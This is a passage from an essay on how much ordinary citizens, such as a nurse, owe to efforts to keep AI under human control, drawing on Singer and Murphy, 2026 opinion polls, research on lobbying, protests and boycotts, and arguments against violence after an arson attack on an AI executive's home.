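If the nurse can do some good, she also has to decide when she has done enough. In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), Peter Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. He ought to wade in, even though his clothes will get muddy. Singer argues that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we must. In his view, this holds however far away the victim is, and however many other people could help but don't.

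Liam Murphy thinks this is unfair to people who do help. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), he argues that helping others is a shared project, and that nobody has to sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their part. This limit applies only to duties to help, so it doesn't allow a researcher to do harm because other researchers do.

Suppose keeping AI under control would take $10 billion a year and 100 million hours of citizens' time, in a country with 260 million adults. If everyone helped equally, each would give $38 and 23 minutes a year. If only one adult in ten helps, Murphy still asks the nurse for $38 and 23 minutes. He might ask her for less and a surgeon for more, since $38 is a bigger sacrifice for the nurse. Singer asks her for about $385 and nearly four hours, to make up for the people who do nothing. If that weren't enough, he would also ask for her overtime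 pay and weekends, and for most of a teacher's summer holiday.

Singer's principle doesn't require any of this to go to AI safety. If the $385 would save more lives by paying for mosquito nets, it should go to them. A very good nurse might also do more good by working an extra shift than by campaigning.

If two children are drowning and the only other adult walks away, Murphy's limit seems to let the remaining adult save one child and go home. Most of us would think that monstrous. But a second rescue does as much good as the first, while much of what citizens can do to influence AI policy either can't be repeated or has less effect when it is. The nurse can vote only once, and her tenth letter to the same senator will have less effect than her first. If she wants to do more than her share, she would do better to persuade nine colleagues to write one letter each.

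This fits Iris Marion Young's view that people who share responsibility for a process can meet that responsibility only by acting together. It also uses the work people already do. A teacher can explain the subject to 30 pupils at a time. A nurse who sees a hospital's AI tool miss seriously ill patients can report a failure that few people at an AI company are in a position to notice.

Another reason for moderation, according to Mowshowitz, is that people who live as if there were no future tend to burn out and become less useful. He recalls that staff at RAND, the American institute that worked on nuclear strategy, didn't pay into their pensions because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. He advises people worried about AI to keep saving for retirement and to have children if they want them.

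### Where the public stands

Most Americans already want, in general terms, what many safety campaigners want. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published in October, eight in ten adults thought the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of those polled said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Only about half thought it highly important for the government to promote innovation, and slightly fewer said the same about competing with China.

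Other polls show similar results. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has barely changed since, so the public formed this view before most of the recent progress. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

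Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive views in every one, though the exact figures depend on the question. It also cites a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But people can be concerned about something when a pollster mentions it and rarely think of it otherwise. Transformer cites a 2025 poll in which extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who was worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks.

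This opinion is also hard to turn into votes. Few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. If they are right, the gap between candidates could be much smaller than the 0.1 percentage points in the example, and a citizen might achieve more by getting both candidates to take the issue seriously.

### Whether public pressure changes policy

Researchers have tested some kinds of pressure by experiment. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending plans, and sent a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those who received them were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. So politicians don't always know what voters think, and telling them can change what they do. This is encouraging for people who want AI under human control, because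 the majority already agrees with them.

Phone calls can work too. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015) arranged for constituents to contact randomly chosen members of Michigan's legislature about a bill against bullying in schools. The contacts raised a member's chance of supporting the bill by about 12 percentage points. If 50 people had contacted each member, each call would have raised that chance by about a quarter of a percentage point on average.

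It would be rash to expect a 12-point effect from a campaign of calls to the US Senate about AI. Matthew Camp, Michael Schwam-Baird and Adam Zelizer ran four experiments on lobbying in two state legislatures and found no effect. State legislators also hear from far fewer people than members of Congress do, and no technology company was spending millions to defeat the bullying bill.

Researchers can use rain to test what protests achieve, because it keeps people away almost at random. On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a conservative movement, held rallies across the United States against taxes and government spending. Andreas Madestam and colleagues (2013) compared places where it rained that day with similar places that stayed dry. Where it was dry, more people protested, Republicans did better in the 2010 elections and members of Congress voted more conservatively afterwards. The researchers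 estimated that each extra protester brought the Republicans 7 to 14 votes. But unlike Tea Party supporters, people worried about AI have no major party to vote for.

A closer parallel is the 1980s campaign to freeze nuclear weapons production. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding resolution for a freeze the next year, but no freeze followed. The campaign may have helped bring about later arms treaties, but historians disagree about how much. By comparison, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people joined the Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco in March 2026, according to Transformer.

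Boycotts fail more often than they succeed. Monroe Friedman looked at 90 American boycotts from the 1970s and judged that about 27% had achieved at least part of their goals. Brayden King (2008) found that companies were more likely to give in when a boycott drew a lot of media attention, and when their sales or reputation had already suffered. If so, a customer who cancels quietly gives up most of her influence. The nurse would do better to cancel along with many others, and to say publicly what the company would have to do to win them back.

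### Whether to build a mass movement

If pressure can work, people in AI safety seem to have made a mistake by avoiding the public for years. Transformer argues that this left a gap that industry lobbyists and populist politicians have filled. Leading the Future, a group of political funds backed by AI executives and investors, has reported raising more than $75 million. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, says that Congress is bound to pass laws on AI and that organised groups of voters will shape them, which would give the safety movement no say unless it had voters' support.

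Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, would rather not build a popular movement. He thinks the field's best assets are its reputation for expertise and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy campaign could damage both. Popular demands, such as a ban on new data centres, don't always make good policy. He also fears that a movement that adopts everybody's complaints about AI will eventually drop the issue of extinction.

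His last worry is serious, since extinction ranks so low among the public's concerns. A politician could satisfy most of a broad movement by protecting truck drivers' jobs without reducing the risk of losing control of AI. But keeping the public out doesn't solve this, because jobs and data centres are already political issues. Voters can reasonably use mass pressure to show politicians that they want somebody to test AI models, though it is a crude way to decide how a company should test them. In New Mexico, legislators changed their votes after learning what their constituents wanted, and the constituents didn't have to draft the budget. The nurse can ask her senator to support independent safety tests without knowing how they work, as long as the movement also includes people who do.

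Some people also fear that alarming the public will lead someone to violence. On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on a public forum run by PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack and said that "violence against anyone is antithetical to everything we stand for". Another group, the Center for AI Safety, parted ways with its new head of public engagement, John Sherman, after recordings emerged in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted his words.

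Transformer observes that someone who expects AI to kill everyone might see burning down an executive's house as the lesser evil. Campaigners can answer that they object above all to AI companies endangering people without their consent, and that an arsonist does the same. The arson also wouldn't prevent the danger, because the company's staff, computers and rivals would remain.

Campaigners also have a practical reason to avoid violence, because a movement that most of the public already supports has a lot to lose from one attack. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan (2011) studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of them to overthrow a government or expel an occupier. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for violent ones, though part of the difference may be because violent campaigns faced harsher governments. Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in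 the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5%, while violent protests probably moved enough white voters towards the Republicans in 1968 to decide the presidential election.
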